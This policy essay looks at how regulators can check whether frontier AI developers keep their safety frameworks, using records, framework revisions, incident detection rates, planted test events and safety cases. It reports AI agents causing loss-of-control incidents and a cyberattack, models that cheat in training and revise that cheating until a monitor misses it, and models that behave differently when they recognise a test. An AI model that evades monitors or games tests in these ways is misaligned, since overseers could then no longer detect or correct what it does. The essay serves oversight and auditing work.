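Records are probably the best place to start. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts a reviewer's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show how people work day to day. Technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's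 own tests. A review that used only organisation charts and minutes would be cheap and safe, but would offer little assurance that the company follows its framework.

A reviewer can work out which records to request by breaking each promise into controls. In one of Homewood and colleagues' examples, a company promises to keep its safety argument accurate after a launch. Five controls support the promise, including a quarterly review of threats and two named people who monitor the argument. The quarterly review should leave four dated records a year. If the company can produce only one, written the week after the regulator's letter, it probably wasn't doing the reviews on schedule.

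A company could backdate its records. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to deposit a daily cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters it. The regulator would not need to see the logs unless it opened an investigation. Logs can also have gaps for innocent reasons. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because systems had reset or runs had ended early, according to Charnock and colleagues. An inspector should therefore check whether gaps cluster around incidents.

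To assess delayed and reversed decisions, the regulator needs a list of every request subject to the control, including those that were approved. Three refusals would mean more if staff had made 20 requests than if they had made 2,000. A refusal that postponed a profitable launch is also far better evidence than one that denied an intern access to a model.

### Edits to the framework

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers the best available data on how openly developers change their rules. It collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traces individual commitments through twelve revisions. Developers had published some account of what they changed for eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, threshold or strength.

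Developers left 64% of these changes undisclosed in their accounts, if disclosure means stating that a commitment changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% under a looser standard that also accepts a mention of the commitment or its general type without the direction. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the stricter standard, developers left 70% of weakenings undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

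In one revision, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example (a doubling of the pace of progress) from a threshold for AI research. The company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label or web address, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Regulators should therefore keep their own dated copies.

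Zhu was the only person who coded the changes behind these figures. Language models repeated the coding and often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account disclosed a change fully or only in part. A silent change may also come from a careless summary rather than an attempt to hide something. But carelessness alone would not explain why developers disclose unfavourable changes less often, so Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling fits the result fairly well.

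Zhu's main results don't show whether developers weaken rules just before launches, and timing alone would be a poor test. Suppose a developer launches six models a year at regular intervals. About 180 days of the year fall within 30 days before a launch, so roughly half of its edits would too, even if staff picked the dates at random. The regulator should instead check whether an edit removed a requirement that the next model was about to fail. To do this, it needs the model's test results and the dates staff received them.

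Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would make suspicious edits easier to find. California requires only the new text and a justification, so a company can justify a revision in general terms without saying which promises it has weakened.

### Answers, staff and detection times

Companies may have good reasons to make different promises in different documents, as Anthropic does in its compliance framework and its voluntary policy, but they should report the same facts to every reader. For example, California and the European Commission should receive the same start date for an incident and the same answer about whether a model underwent a particular test.

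Disagreement between a company's answers to different regulators deserves more weight than agreement, because a company can easily send them all the same inaccurate document. Regulators should first check whether the answers differ because the regulators defined terms differently. If not, they can ask the company to explain the specific discrepancy, which will be hard to do by describing its policies. Regulators would need permission to share the answers with each other, which confidentiality rules may restrict.

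Staff can reveal problems that no document records. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes whistleblower protections and internal reporting channels as ways to bring out early warnings. However, the number of reports is a poor measure, because a company with none could have excellent controls or staff who keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will help, or stand to gain financially from a launch.

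A regulator could learn more by counting how many reports led to a change and how long each change took. An evaluator could also choose 20 engineers at random and privately ask each one who can stop a training run at night. If they give six different names, the company has a problem, even if its reporting data look good.

The time between an event and its detection measures how long a control leaves the company exposed. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. But the average time can mislead because it covers only events that somebody eventually found. A developer that catches obvious failures within an hour and misses all the others will report an average of an hour or less. If it then improves its monitoring and discovers a breach from the year before, the average will rise. Regulators should ask for the start and detection dates of each event, and treat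 any average with suspicion.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Incident counts, such as the 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI, have a similar problem because better detection raises them. They also depend on what is counted as one incident. The Vanguard USA reports that California describes the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

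A falling incident count could be a bad sign. According to California's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI has published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, a developer might report fewer incidents each year because its monitors miss more of them.

Biologists face the same problem when they count animals they can't all see. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about half of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software. If one search finds *n*₁ events, another finds *n*₂, and *m* events appear in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

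Suppose a developer has found 80 cases in which it lost control of its AI agents, and outsiders, such as companies the agents attacked, have independently found 20. The overlap between the two lists is invented to show how much it matters.

| | 16 events on both lists | 4 events on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outsiders' events that the developer also found | 16/20, or 80% | 4/20, or 20% |
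| Estimated total | 80 × 20 / 16 = 100 | 80 × 20 / 4 = 400 |
| Known events | 84 | 96 |
| Estimated events that everyone missed | 16 | 304 |

The developer reports 80 incidents in both columns, but it detects four-fifths of its failures in one and only one-fifth in the other, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the raw count alone.

Lists this short give imprecise estimates. If 4 of the outsiders' 20 events appear on the developer's list, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 8% to 42%, which implies a total of roughly 190 to 990 events. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates. Still, even 190 events would be more than twice the developer's own count, so a rough estimate could justify an investigation.

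### When the two lists are not independent

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every event is equally easy to find, which will often be untrue of AI incidents. The method also needs separate counts of the events found by the first searcher alone, by the second alone, and by both, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes for two inspectors looking for defects.

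The assumptions can fail. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 noisy events and 300 quiet ones. The developer finds 80% of the noisy events and outsiders find 20% of them, but nobody finds any quiet ones. The lists would contain 80 and 20 events, with about 16 on both. The formula gives a total of 100 when the true figure is 400. Events that are easy for one searcher to find are often easy for the other, so the method will tend to overstate the share of events detected.

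The estimate will instead be too high if a developer watches mainly its internal systems while outsiders see only attacks on theirs, because the two lists will have little overlap. Outsiders may also tell the developer about an event, or learn of it from the developer, which puts the event on both lists even though only one side detected it. The regulator should therefore record who found each event first and exclude any that one side learned about from the other.

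An evaluator can estimate a developer's detection rate without two independent lists by planting a known number of harmless test events, such as an agent trying to open a forbidden file, and counting how many the developer detects. If the developer detects 16 of 20, its detection rate is about 80%.

This replaces one assumption with another, that the planted events resemble real ones. Anthropic's monitoring of model training detected about 90% of known cheating methods, according to Charnock and colleagues. But when a model could repeatedly revise its cheating in response to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the tested methods fell below the threshold for a serious alert. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. Both results are useful, but neither gives a detection rate that applies to every agent.

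The evaluator must also plant events in systems that the developer may not be monitoring. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its checks on agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who planted events only in monitored traffic would have missed that gap.

Agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This matters less if the evaluator scripts the suspicious action herself, because she is testing the monitor and the staff rather than the agent's intentions.

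### Comparing companies before and after a law

Even measuring controls well would not show whether a law had improved them. Because the new laws start at different times, researchers would normally be able to compare companies under a new law with companies it does not yet cover, and then see whether the second group improves once the law covers them too.

Comparing regulated developers with unregulated ones is very difficult in frontier AI, because most of the companies operate in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, California will already have regulated those companies for a year. The remaining option is to compare each company with its own past, but other things have changed too. A developer that tightens its monitoring in 2027 may be responding to New York's law, the lawsuit against OpenAI, more capable models or an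 embarrassing incident of its own.

In Zhu's data, developers failed to disclose 60% of material changes under the stricter standard in three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five revisions completed afterwards. This is some evidence against a large, immediate improvement in disclosure, but eight revisions can't establish the law's effect. Without it, developers might have disclosed even less in the later revisions.

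Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold, but few if any may be close to it, and a company could delay booking revenue to stay below it. The computing thresholds allow a comparison within a single company. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so an inspector in Europe could check whether a developer applies its internal controls only to models above the American threshold. If it does, the company might be doing only what the law requires, although it might also have good reasons to guard weaker models less closely.

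*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) suggests that regulators decide case by case whether to cover models between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. This could catch dangerous models that need little computing power, but it would make later comparisons harder because regulators would choose the models that worried them most. If regulators could not inspect every borderline model, choosing some by lottery would preserve a fair comparison.

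Evaluators can also compare teams within each developer. Suppose a company is introducing a new monitor to 40 research teams and randomly chooses 20 to receive it first. An evaluator then plants three test events in every team. If staff detect 48 of the 60 events in teams with the monitor and 24 of the 60 in the others, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Some teams would have to wait longer for protection, but most large installations happen in stages anyway.

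This experiment would show whether the monitor works, but not whether a law caused the company to install it. For a regulator deciding whether a developer is safe enough to continue, whether the monitor works is usually the more urgent question. Legislators deciding whether to copy Illinois's law need to know whether the law caused the change, but they may have to decide without knowing.

### Gaming the measurements

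Companies will change their behaviour once they know what regulators measure. A developer could shorten its detection times by adopting a narrower definition of an incident, or create a record of refusals by inviting requests it intends to refuse. It could also have one legal team approve every answer to every regulator. Zhu warns that a company could meet a duty to list changes by marking every edit, including trivial ones, without pointing out the ones that matter.

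*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming and letting auditors define their own measures instead of only checking those the company selected. Letting auditors define their own measures conflicts with the need for comparable results. If every auditor uses a different test, a pass at one developer may mean much less than a pass at another.

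Ayobami gives an example of standardisation from banking. American banks designed their own stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Under a law passed in 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them common scenarios, so that no bank could choose an easy one. AI regulators could run some common tests at every developer and keep others secret. Like restaurants under hygiene rules, companies would know their duties in advance but not when an inspector was coming or what she would check.

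Determined fraud is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, regulators can make forged records harder and riskier to produce, but they can't be sure of catching a company that forges them well. They should allow for this when estimating how often a company without working controls would pass.

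### Who gets tested

Enforcement can distort the evidence if regulators investigate some companies much more than others. OpenAI complains that California has singled it out, and it also faces suits from at least eight other states over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press. The attack on Hugging Face gave California a good reason to investigate OpenAI. But a regulator that compared companies by how many lawsuits they faced, or how many of their failures came out in court, would partly be measuring its own choice of targets.

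Selective enforcement also affects what companies disclose. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse to take part. If a developer finds 80 incidents, reports them and gets sued, its competitors may decide to search less carefully for their own.

Regulators could give every covered developer the same basic tests, such as 20 planted events a year, and investigate further after a serious incident. The common tests would let regulators compare developers, and the extra investigations would address known dangers. Regulators should also penalize a developer less for a failure it finds than for one it hides. A developer that discovers a breach through its own monitoring should receive a lighter penalty than one that learns about an equally serious breach from the victim.

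### Working controls can be the wrong controls

A company could pass all these tests and still be unsafe. Its monitor might catch every attempt to open a forbidden file but miss a new kind of attack. Its launch gate might reliably enforce a threshold that is far too high. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to manage the risk.

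Compliance is useful to measure even though it shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. A company that can't carry out its own rules won't benefit from better ones until it fixes that problem. Compliance also makes it easier to study whether the rules are adequate. If a control ran exactly as planned and a dangerous event still happened, the plan was probably inadequate, but if nobody ran the control, we learn little about whether it would have worked.

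Safety cases could connect the two kinds of review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Industries including healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developer. The external reviewers examined the argument using an established method called Assurance 2.0. A review like this can find a missing step or an unsupported assumption, even if every fact the developer cites is true.

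A safety case can also state how well each control has to work. Suppose a developer argues that its two monitors together will miss fewer than 1% of an agent's harmful actions. In tests with planted events, each monitor catches 80%. If the monitors fail independently, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is four times the limit. If they tend to miss the same actions, the combined miss rate could be as high as 20%. In either case the developer's argument fails, even if both monitors work as designed.

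Regulators would still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable, and experts may disagree about that for years. In the meantime, regulators can require developers to state the level of performance that each safety argument depends on. Evaluators can then test those figures, even if they think the company has chosen the wrong limit.
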